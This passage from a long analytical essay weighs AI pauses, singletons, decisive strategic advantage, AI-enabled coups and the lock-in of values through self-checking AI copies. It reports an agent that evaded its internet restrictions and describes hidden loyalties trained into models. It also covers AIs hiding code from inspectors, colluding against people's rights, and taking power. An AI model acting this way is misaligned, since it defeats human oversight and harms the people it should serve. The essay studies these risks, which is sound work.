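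The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI also paused some of its work on its most capable models in September, including training, after an agent got around its internet restrictions. By mid-November, however, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, and METR had reported the speed-up at Anthropic. These proposals had not yet produced a lasting slowdown.

A prohibition would also become harder to enforce as training became more efficient. Governments can find the huge data centres that today's leading models need more easily than they can find a few researchers with ordinary computers. If training efficiency kept tripling every year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train now would take about 400 in five years. A ban that also slowed research into better algorithms would last longer. But if it applied only to superintelligence, it would still allow gradual disempowerment, because companies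 and governments could keep replacing people with less capable systems.

Slower development would give people more time to work out how to supervise the machines. In the earlier example, if machine effort doubled every two years instead of every year, machines would do half the work after about 13 years and 99.9% after about 33. People would have some 16 more years before the machines were doing almost everything.

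## Would one power decide, or many?

A world run by superintelligences could have one authority at the top or thousands of competing ones. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a *singleton* as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency can block any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and controls the main features of its territory, including taxes and the division of land.

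A singleton could be a single AI, a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or a shared institution such as a permanent alliance of the leading powers. Bostrom also counts a moral code that spreads everywhere because its followers favour one another. People inside a singleton might still vote, compete and disagree about almost everything, and an AI in charge could limit itself to a few background rules that nobody noticed from day to day. But a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach.

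The alternative is a world of several powers with no authority above them. These powers might be superintelligences with their own aims, or people, companies and states that each have superintelligences working for them.

Bostrom thinks life from Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually. He points to the growing scale of social organisation, from hunter-gatherer bands through city-states to nations and international bodies. But this trend has sometimes reversed. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today, largely because empires broke up. Bostrom's definition of a singleton is also so broad that very different futures would confirm his hypothesis, from a dictatorship to a shared moral code.

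### What a head start is worth

One route to a singleton is a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate the world. A reader of KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a set of notes on Bostrom's book, gives the example of the Spanish in the Americas, where a few hundred men with better technology twice conquered an empire of millions. Others reply that the conquests also depended heavily on disease and local allies. Daniel Kokotajlo answers that an AI could also use human factions, so its takeover might look like an ordinary war until it was over.

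The value of a lead depends on its length and the pace of progress. If one developer is six months behind another, and research runs ten times as fast as today, those six months equal five years of progress at today's rate.

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) uses this arithmetic to argue that one project could gain a decisive lead without a sudden jump in ability. He thinks that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the world as it was 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If AI brings progress like that of the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, he sees at least a 30% chance that a single project could take over the world if it chose to.

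| Lead | Worth at 10 times the earlier pace | Worth at 100 times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 2.5 years | 25 years |
| 6 months | 5 years | 50 years |
| 7 months | 5.8 years | 58 years |
| 3 years | 30 years | 300 years |

(Kokotajlo values a six-month lead at 15 to 150 years, which is three times what his assumptions imply.)

Around the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models anyone could download trailed the best closed models by about three months on average, and that Chinese models had trailed American ones by about seven months since 2023. If progress were ten times faster, neither gap would come close to the 30 years that Kokotajlo thinks necessary, but if it were a hundred times faster, the seven-month gap would equal about 58 years of progress at the original pace.

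The gaps among the leading companies are harder to measure. Naam attributes much of Anthropic's public rise to catching up with competitors, which suggests that leads can disappear. But METR's assessment of Anthropic included unreleased models, so public comparisons can miss a private lead. The table also assumes that the follower speeds up on the same schedule as the leader. If one company doubles its pace and its rival does not, the gap grows each year by a year's worth of progress at the old pace.

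Critics often object that a single project could gain a decisive lead only by innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo replies that a project can keep its own discoveries secret while using everything that others publish. Suppose outsiders publish 80 discoveries a year, the leader keeps 12 of its own secret, and its closest rival keeps 10. After three years the leader can use 276 discoveries and the rival 270. The leader is ahead even though it made far fewer discoveries than the rest of the world, but its lead is only about 2%. That lead would become decisive only if the extra discoveries sped up the leader's research, as they would in an intelligence explosion.

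### What shrinks a lead

Copying is usually easier than inventing. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. OpenAI's announcement of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, made such systems much easier to reproduce. When a company sells access to its AI, rivals can also train their own models on the AI's answers.

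Rivals can steal technology they cannot develop themselves. Kokotajlo expects spying to speed up much less than research, because companies would still employ people and use roughly the same computer networks. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still needed four more years to build a bomb. A commenter on a forum copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* adds that once AIs had replaced a laboratory's staff, it would have no employees to recruit as spies. However, a thief who copied a finished model's file could gain months of progress in a day.

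No country can make advanced chips alone without a large short-term loss of output. The most advanced chipmaking machines come from ASML in the Netherlands, and many of the best chips come from TSMC in Taiwan. Factories are also spread around the world. If American AIs told German workers how to build new robots, the first robots would be in German factories, and Germany could tax, study or seize them.

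Nuclear weapons weaken Kokotajlo's comparison with the past. A fleet of 1850 could not hurt an ironclad of 1880, but the Trident II missile entered service in 1990 and still arms American and British submarines. A country 30 years behind in AI could still destroy its rival's cities. To remove that threat, the leader would have to find the submarines, shoot down the missiles or disable the chain of command, probably all at once. A superintelligence might work out how, but somebody would still have to build and test the necessary sensors and weapons. A rival that saw this coming might attack while its own missiles still worked.

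### Outgrowing everyone else

Forethought considers how one power could become dominant without war. If growth gets faster as an economy gets larger, the largest economy could pull away from the rest. In Forethought's model, output at time t is Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is starting output and k is a constant. If one bloc starts with 60% of world output and does not trade with the other 40%, its share reaches 86% when its own output has grown tenfold and 98% when it has grown a hundredfold.

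The United States has only about 25% of world output, so a bloc of all the other countries would outgrow it. To outgrow that bloc, the United States would first need to pass 50%. Forethought considers this plausible because Britain's share of the world economy grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and because the United States and its allies together already have more than half of world output.

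Forethought finds copying the most convincing objection. To keep its lead, the United States would have to stop its own companies from selling to much of the world, which would make the country poorer in the short run. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution and sets American dominance as a goal. But its strategy relies partly on technology exports, which Forethought expects to help other countries catch up.

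A lead gained this way might also be temporary, because followers would catch up once the leader reached the limits of technology. The leader could prevent this by claiming most of the solar system's energy and materials first.

A single company would find it harder to outgrow the world. In Forethought's example, a company acquires $1 trillion of equipment and has nine months before a competitor matches its AI. To overtake the $400 trillion of equipment that everyone else owns, its own stock of equipment would have to double every month. Forethought estimates one doubling a year just after human-level AI, which would leave the company with only about $1.7 trillion at the end of the nine months. Forethought later added that faster doubling would be more plausible after a software intelligence explosion.

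### Seizing power from within

*The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, argues that superintelligence will give the leading country a decisive military and economic advantage, so democracies must stay ahead. This argument treats the leading country as a single actor. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) asks who would control the AI inside that country.

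Coups have always needed many people's cooperation, but a head of government who replaced officials and soldiers with AIs loyal only to him could seize power without it. An employee of an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into a model that the army later adopted, and the model might pass that loyalty on when it helped build its successors. A small group could also keep the best systems for itself and use them to plan, hack and design weapons. Davidson and colleagues recommend training AI to refuse to help with coups, having outsiders check models for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the most powerful systems.

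A commenter warns that the plotters might not keep the power they seized. They would have to trust their AI with the takeover and would have few people to check it, so an AI with other aims could take power for itself.

A coup in one country would create a singleton only if that country could dominate the others. But it would make a deliberate attempt at dominance more likely, because a dictator could block exports that private companies would otherwise fight to keep.

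### The case for many powers

Hanson (2023), in *What are reasonable AI fears?*, argues that a single winner would need three rare things: a very uneven jump in technology, an advance that improves abilities broadly, and a powerful technology that stays secret for a long time. If each had a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of all three would be 0.1%. But a reader points out that self-improvement could bring both a broad advance and a sudden jump. If those two always came together, the chance of all three would be 1%. In *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, Hanson also complains that Bostrom's book "basically just assumes the scenario".

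In the discussion of *Superintelligence 7*, Christiano notes that a team that spent $1 billion and became 10,000 times as productive would still produce only a modest fraction of world output. Multiplying the two figures gives $10 trillion, less than a tenth of the total. He also thinks governments would be more likely to confiscate the team's assets than the team would be to steal everyone else's. Another commenter replies that the team would not need half the economy if it could gain control of the world's armies.

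A company that spent $100 billion a year would need only a hundredfold gain to reach the same $10 trillion. Christiano also allows that a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could suddenly own 90% of their value if AI research became far more important than anyone had expected. He thinks this is unlikely, and that clear communication about what was coming would make it even less likely.

Power could be less centralised if AI develops as the services Drexler describes, because many companies could supply them and customers could use one company's system to check another's. This would make it harder for one system to take control, but it would not stop a government from taking over all the suppliers.

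### What competition would select for

Without a singleton, the long-term future depends partly on what competition rewards. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) warns that competition might eliminate everything people value even as technology keeps improving. He claims only that past progress gives no assurance against this, not that it will happen.

In his first scenario, uploaded minds hire specialised programs to do more and more of their thinking, including arithmetic, language and eventually personal decisions. An upload that did all its own thinking would lose business to more efficient competitors. The economy could end up full of highly intelligent programs that are not conscious. In the second scenario, the workers are still conscious, but they have given up music, love and games because constant drudgery produces more.

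People have some freedom from such pressure today, partly because they reproduce slowly and often choose to have few children. Uploads could copy themselves in days, and unlimited copying would push their incomes down to the cost of running them, as in Hanson's economy of ems. Art and humour might survive as ways to show off ability, like a peacock's tail, but Bostrom suspects that a trusted inspector could certify a mind's abilities more efficiently.

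A power that grew slightly more slowly than its rivals would end up with a tiny share, like the company that had people review every decision. If one of two equally large powers used enough of its resources for pleasure that it grew only 1.8-fold each time the other doubled, its share would fall from half to below 1% after about 45 doublings. That many doublings would take humanity's present energy use to the Sun's whole output.

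Bostrom concludes that if competition were leading to this outcome, only a singleton could reliably prevent it. A single country could tax the programs that replace conscious minds and subsidise lives worth living, but it would fall behind countries that didn't. A singleton could adopt the same policies without being overtaken, because it would have no competitors.

Christiano rejects this whole model of the future. One reason to doubt it is that a power that values music could expand as fast as its rivals, then use its gains for concerts once there was nothing left to claim. This would require its values to last until then and its property to be safe. Bostrom doubts that either would be certain, since new minds could develop different values and stronger rivals could steal resources or influence the law.

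### Bargains between superintelligences

Fighting destroys resources, so rivals usually have something to gain from an agreement. Suppose two powers dispute 100 units of resources and a war would destroy 20. If each has an even chance of winning the remaining 80, each can expect 40 units from war, so both would be better off with a 50–50 split. If one has a 70% chance of winning, it can expect 56 units and the other 24, so a 65–35 split would still be better for both.

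Human states face similar choices and still go to war, partly because they can't trust each other's promises. A power that expects to become stronger will be tempted to break today's agreement later. Superintelligences might be able to make more reliable promises. Bostrom imagines advanced minds that let others inspect their thoughts and make their own loyalty to an alliance permanent. If a general war broke out, rival coalitions would bid for allies, and some of those with goals beyond growth could bargain for permanent protection.

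Inspection has limits, because an AI could show its rivals one copy of its code and hide another with different orders. A reliable agreement might therefore require monitoring computers and factories as well as code.

In a 2007 talk quoted in the discussion of *Superintelligence 7*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro proposed that humans and AIs live under a common constitution. People would be too slow to police the AIs, but the AIs could police each other if each had an interest in stopping lawbreakers. However, the AIs might gain more by agreeing among themselves to ignore people's rights.

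Trade would not necessarily protect people either. If a person's work was worth $1 a day, but the land and energy that kept them alive could earn $2 a day running a machine, the machine's owner would profit more from taking those resources than from hiring the person. People would need property rights that the stronger side was willing or forced to respect.

Bostrom notes that a permanent alliance able to enforce its rules on every member would be a kind of singleton. A looser agreement could still prevent wars or ban certain weapons, but the powers would keep competing over everything it did not cover.

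### Who would steer?

The way to influence the future depends on which of these worlds emerges.

| World | Who chooses its broad course | What someone could influence beforehand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One AI rules | The AI, according to its goals | How developers train it, before it gains its lead |
| One state or person rules through obedient AI | Whoever gives the orders | Who may command the AI, and who can stop them |
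| A shared institution rules | Its members | The founding rules, and who gets a vote |
| Many powers compete without binding agreements | Possibly nobody | Property rights, starting shares and the chance of a later agreement |

The values claim would clearly be true only if an AI with its own aims ruled. If people kept control of a state or shared institution whose AIs obeyed them, only the workforce claim would be true.

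If many superintelligences competed, they could make every large decision without any of them choosing the overall result, much as no single driver chooses a traffic jam. Changing one system's values might then achieve little, because a rival could take its place, whereas the same change to a single ruling AI could affect everything it controlled.

That makes a singleton both an opportunity and a danger. Bostrom points out that when a single country goes bad, its people can sometimes flee, other countries can intervene, and more successful societies offer a model for reform. Under a bad singleton there would be nowhere else to go, and the singleton might last a very long time. A good one could reduce this danger by preserving different societies within its borders, though they would survive only as long as it allowed.

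## Could early decisions last for millions of years?

A singleton could make its choices last only if it escaped everything that has ended earlier governments. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that advanced AI would make this possible, and that an institution could keep pursuing almost any chosen set of values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They don't claim that anyone is likely to do this.

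On one definition, a feature of civilisation locks in when uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run falls sharply. This covers both rules that nobody can change and rules that the people in power could change but almost certainly won't. William MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) treats the second kind as a central case.

### Why earlier rulers and values did not last

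Death has limited every ruler's power, and successors often want different things. Mary I of England burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. A few years later her half-sister Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass. Other regimes fall to their own people, as in Romania in 1989, when the army changed sides and the government collapsed within days. Others fall to foreign armies. The Khmer Rouge abolished religion in Cambodia after taking power in 1975, but Vietnam invaded and overthrew them less than four years later.

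Values also change while a state survives. The Roman Empire began its harshest persecution of Christians in 303 and made Christianity its official religion in 380.

MacAskill accepts that history has changed constantly, but doubts that this is much evidence about the future. A roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, and then it settles in one slot. He expects new technology to remove the causes of change one by one.

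| What ended earlier regimes | How advanced AI could prevent it | What would have to go right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Death | AIs and uploads do not age, and medicine might stop ageing in people | Someone keeps the hardware or the treatments working |
| Succession | Rulers copy themselves or design their successors' values | The successors turn out as designed |
| Rebellion | Loyal AIs and robots do the policing and fighting | They stay loyal and outnumber everyone else |
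| Conquest | No rival exists, or defence is much easier than attack | Later inventions do not change this |
| Drift | Stored originals check the systems that replace them | The originals can judge cases they never foresaw |

### How an AI could keep values fixed

A written constitution survives for as long as someone copies the text, but its effect depends on readers whose understanding changes. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that AI would make it possible to preserve the reader too. MacAskill describes how a dominant power could use this:

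1. It trains an AI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it.
2. It gives the AI control of the army and police, which by then consist mostly of robots and other AIs.
3. It stores copies of the AI in many places.
4. It regularly reloads an original copy, which checks whether the working AIs still have the goals they started with.

MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US Constitution.

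The checks matter because an AI has to keep learning, and new experiences could shift its values. Human values seem to consist of many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought. If an AI's values are like that, engineers couldn't protect them as they could protect goals stored in a separate file. A cautious institution could keep its AIs away from anything that made them behave unpredictably, but the institution might then handle some problems badly.

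All of this assumes that someone can give an AI a chosen goal and make it keep that goal, which nobody can yet do reliably. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suspect that enough time and effort would solve the problem. They think that if people keep building more capable AI without solving it, the result would probably be a world run by AIs with unintended aims, rather than a return to ordinary history.

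MacAskill also imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. A later dictator might not need much surveillance, because the citizens could be minds designed to approve of the regime.

A regime would not need all these tools at the start. In a process MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity", leaders who can secure power for 10 years use that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. After 17 such periods, they would have ruled for about 1.3 million years. Their chance of lasting that long would be 84% if they had a 99% chance of getting through each period, but only 17% if they had a 90% chance. To rule indefinitely, they would have to keep reducing the risk of losing power in each period.

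### Copies that repair each other

Digital copies can last far longer than any machine that holds them. Suppose an institution stores copies of its founding AI in several places and each year replaces any that differ from the majority. Suppose also that each copy has a 0.001 chance of failing in any year, independently of the others.

With nine copies, the comparison goes wrong only if at least five fail in the same year. There are 126 ways to choose five copies out of nine, so the chance of this is about 126 × 0.001⁵, or 1.3 in 10 trillion, each year. Over a billion years, it is about 1 in 8,000.

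| Number of copies | Chance that a majority fails in one year | Average time until this happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 years |
| 3 | 3 in a million | 330,000 years |
| 5 | 1 in 100 million | 100 million years |
| 9 | 1.3 in 10 trillion | 8 trillion years |

Most of this durability comes from replacing damaged copies. Without replacements, there would be an even chance that a majority of the nine copies would fail within about 700 years. The storage would cost little, since only a few crucial files would need this much protection.

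The result no longer holds if one event can damage most of the copies at once. Suppose such an event has a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year. It is then about eight million times as likely as five independent failures, and the archive lasts a million years on average, however many copies it has. Its chance of surviving for a billion years is practically zero.

Natural disasters could stop early decisions from lasting. In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad cites an estimate that an asteroid more than a kilometre wide hits the Earth about once every 600,000 years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that the main global danger from natural disasters is dust that blocks sunlight for a few years, which an AI civilisation could survive by using other sources of energy. It could also keep copies on other planets.

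Distance between sites gives less protection against an enemy who attacks all of them, or a faulty repair program that they all use. The institution could use different hardware and separately written software at each site. But every copy has to hold the same values and interpret them the same way, so all nine copies would contain any mistake in the original reasoning.

### What could be locked in

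Human extinction would be permanent, but other intelligent life might later occupy this part of the universe. MacAskill thinks that if most other mammals survived, there would be a better than even chance that another species eventually built a civilisation. If none did, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle the region. Together, these guesses imply a less than one-in-four chance that the region would stay empty after humans died out.

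A ruling institution could last while its policies changed, much as the British monarchy has survived the loss of nearly all its power. Values could also outlast the institution that first adopted them. MacAskill gives the example of the liberal values in the US Constitution, which have survived for over two centuries in modified form. If the United States led the world to superintelligence and AI then enforced institutions based on those values, the country's founders would have influenced the very distant future.

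Values could also become locked in without a dictator. If parents and companies designed new minds to share the morals of the day, no later generation would question them. People might also edit their own minds to make themselves certain of a religion whatever the evidence, or permanently loyal to a political party.

A division of territory could last even if its owners had nothing else in common. Forethought notes that the solar system offers about a billion times as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun, so whoever seized it could make a temporary lead permanent. Beyond the solar system, whoever reached a star system first could keep it indefinitely if it was easier to defend than to conquer. If star systems were auctioned instead, the auction would favour whoever was richest at the time.

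The expansion of the universe would make the division much harder to undo between distant galaxies. A fleet sent to retake a galaxy would have to bring its own energy and materials, while the defenders could use those of the whole galaxy. Once two galaxies had moved out of each other's reach, neither could even send the other a message. MacAskill suggests that the first probes could build radio telescopes to receive further instructions from home. Those who launched the probes could then change their minds for a while, but eventually new instructions could no longer reach them.

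Goldstein and Salib (2026) object in *Liberalism Forever* that the first owners of a resource rarely stay dominant. Rockefeller and Carnegie once dominated American oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Owners sell to people who can make better use of a resource, inventors find substitutes, and governments can break up monopolies, as the American government did with Standard Oil.

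This is a good objection for mines on the Moon, because their owners would still have customers, competitors and a government, but it is much weaker for galaxies whose owners can no longer trade with one another. Even where trade is possible, MacAskill expects the final distribution to depend heavily on the first one, since owners start bargaining from what they already have.

### New circumstances, changes of mind and outsiders

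Preserving a value exactly does not settle what it requires in a new situation. Suppose a constitution gives every person one vote, and then uploads become able to copy themselves. If each copy gets a vote, a rich upload could win any election by buying computers to run more copies. If all the copies share one vote, copies that have lived separate lives for a century would have to agree on how to cast it.

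The institution could ask its original AI, but that AI might know nothing about uploads, and teaching it about them could change its values. The institution could teach many fresh copies in different ways and see whether they agreed, which would expose some mistakes but not a flaw they all shared. In a civilisation devoted to happiness, for example, an AI might argue that a new kind of mind would be twice as happy for the same energy. If the argument were wrong in a way that none of the copies could detect, they might all vote to replace everyone with minds that feel nothing. A ban on new moral arguments would reduce this danger but would also preserve any mistakes the founders had made.

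A dictator might also reflect, regret what they had done and give up power. MacAskill doubts that many would, because immortality would give them a selfish reason to stay and people who become dictators are more likely to be cruel or narcissistic. Even people with good intentions might think it reckless to give up power if fascists could later take over. Karnofsky's *Weak point in most important century lock in* adds that rulers may have less to gain from change as scientific and technological improvements run out.

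Goldstein and Salib think the whole argument gives too little attention to politics. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance, but no such institution has ever existed. Elections, courts, individual rights and divided powers help to prevent one. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that the great powers might create one by agreement, with an AI that gives each side part of what it wants. Goldstein and Salib reply that countries can already make commitments through contracts, elections and laws, and see no clear reason to prefer commitments that could last forever.

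MacAskill replies that lock-in doesn't require a world ruler. One country could fix its own constitution and then keep a stable share of world power. Rivals could sign a treaty that AIs on both sides would enforce, which they might prefer to war. These possibilities weaken the objection, but Goldstein and Salib are right that the technical argument doesn't show how likely either is.

They also question how much locked-in values would matter, since markets can give people what they want even when everyone is selfish. This argument is strongest if a good life means getting what you want. They concede that locked-in values could be more worrying if something else matters, such as pleasure, art or friendship.

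Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman recognise two limits on how long an institution from Earth could remain stable. Usable energy will eventually run out, and an alien civilisation might already be stronger than the institution when the two met. Even on Hanson and colleagues' estimate of when they would meet, roughly 200 million years or more of stability would be possible.

### Can anyone predict the effects?

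Thorstad's paper is about *longtermism*, roughly the view that in a large class of decisions, the best option is whatever is best for the long-term future. He argues that this class is smaller than many longtermists think, and gives three reasons.

Most effects of historical events fade. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Half a century after the bombing of Japan and Vietnam, researchers found no significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the areas hit hardest and those hit least. Economists have found a few possible lasting effects, such as lower social trust in the parts of Africa that lost the most people to the slave trade. But these findings are often disputed, and most of the events behind them also had enormous effects at the time.

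Second, good and bad possibilities tend to cancel out. Rome's destruction of Carthage changed the course of Western history, but even now it is hard to say whether the change was for the better. Thorstad illustrates how little a noisy forecast should move us with a simple model. Before seeing the forecast, you think an action is as likely to do good as harm. Afterwards, you multiply the forecast by

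D = 1/(1 + σₑ²/σᵤ²)

where σₑ is the typical size of the forecasting error and σᵤ is the typical size of the effects you thought possible. If the two are equal, you keep half of the forecast benefit. If the error is ten times as large, you keep about 1%.

Third, people can choose only among options they know about. There may be some group of children whose medical treatment would transform the distant future, but no donor could identify them.

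Thorstad allows for exceptions, and his main example is an American programme to find dangerous asteroids. It cost $70 million and has mapped about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide. He puts the cost at about $7 for each expected future life saved, using the lowest of several estimates of how many people will ever live. (His stated figures actually give about $42,000, which is more than the best charities need to save a life today. With most of the higher estimates, the programme would still look far cheaper.)

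MacAskill responds to the evidence of fading effects by arguing that the past is a poor guide if AI removes the causes of change. For example, a study of bombed cities can't show how long an AI-enforced constitution would last. He estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, and that most of that will come from events other than extinction or AI taking power from people.

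This reply works less well against the problem of cancellation. A decision's effects could last for a billion years even if nobody today can tell whether they would be good or bad. A world ruled forever by a sadist would probably be worse than one with many centres of power, but it is much harder to say which of two reasonable constitutions would be better in a million years. Thorstad's argument and MacAskill's are therefore partly compatible. The few people who decide who commands the first superintelligences may face one of Thorstad's exceptions, while the effects of most people's choices still fade.

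### Keeping options open

One response to the risk of a permanent mistake is to delay permanent decisions. MacAskill and Ord have proposed a *long reflection*, a period in which humanity makes itself safe from catastrophe and then works out what is valuable, before it settles space or fixes its values. In *Quotes about the long reflection*, MacAskill describes it as a goal that people with very different values could share. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, collects suggested lengths from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to perhaps a million years.

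Such a pause would put very few galaxies out of reach, but it could have serious political drawbacks. Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, argues that humanity might have to make irreversible choices before the reflection could begin. To eliminate the risk of nuclear war, for example, the world might need a global government or a single power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. Whether to create one is the kind of question that the reflection is supposed to answer. The Effective Altruism Forum's *Long reflection* raises the possibility that achieving safety and keeping options open can't be separate stages, because people always have to trade one against the other.

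A ban on irreversible change would also need someone to enforce it. Goldstein and Salib point out that at 3% growth a year, the economy would be more than 360 times as large after 200 years. They argue that a society could not spend two centuries preparing for such a change unless it first stopped the growth. Hanson worries that people would grow used to a static world and come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it forever, causing the lock-in it was meant to prevent.

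A commenter in *Robin Hanson on the long reflection* replies that the disagreement is really about values, because Hanson doesn't share the aim of making the far future good by present human standards. That may explain why he sees little benefit in the reflection, but it doesn't address his point about the veto.

Superintelligences could shorten the process by doing millions of years' worth of thinking in an hour. Goldstein and Salib ask what would happen if the machines reached conclusions that most people rejected. If society had to obey, people would have lost control to the machines, but if the machines could only argue their case, they might persuade hardly anyone.

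MacAskill's *Better Futures* essays (2025), which include *Persistent Path-Dependence*, also propose more limited measures. Goldstein and Salib approve of several, including protection against AI-enabled coups, wide access to superintelligent advisers and the rule of law in space. They are more critical of other ideas that MacAskill raises without endorsing, such as common ownership of space. They think shared resources tend to be wasted and that clear property rights of moderate size usually work better.

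A temporary rule might avoid some of these problems. For instance, countries could agree to make no permanent claims outside the solar system for 50 years, after which the ban would end unless every member voted to renew it. Any one country could then end the ban by refusing to renew it. This would remove Hanson's veto, but it would also let the most impatient country decide for everyone. If AIs enforced the end date so strictly that no vote could move it, the end date would itself be a small lock-in, because people could not extend the ban even if they found a good reason to wait.
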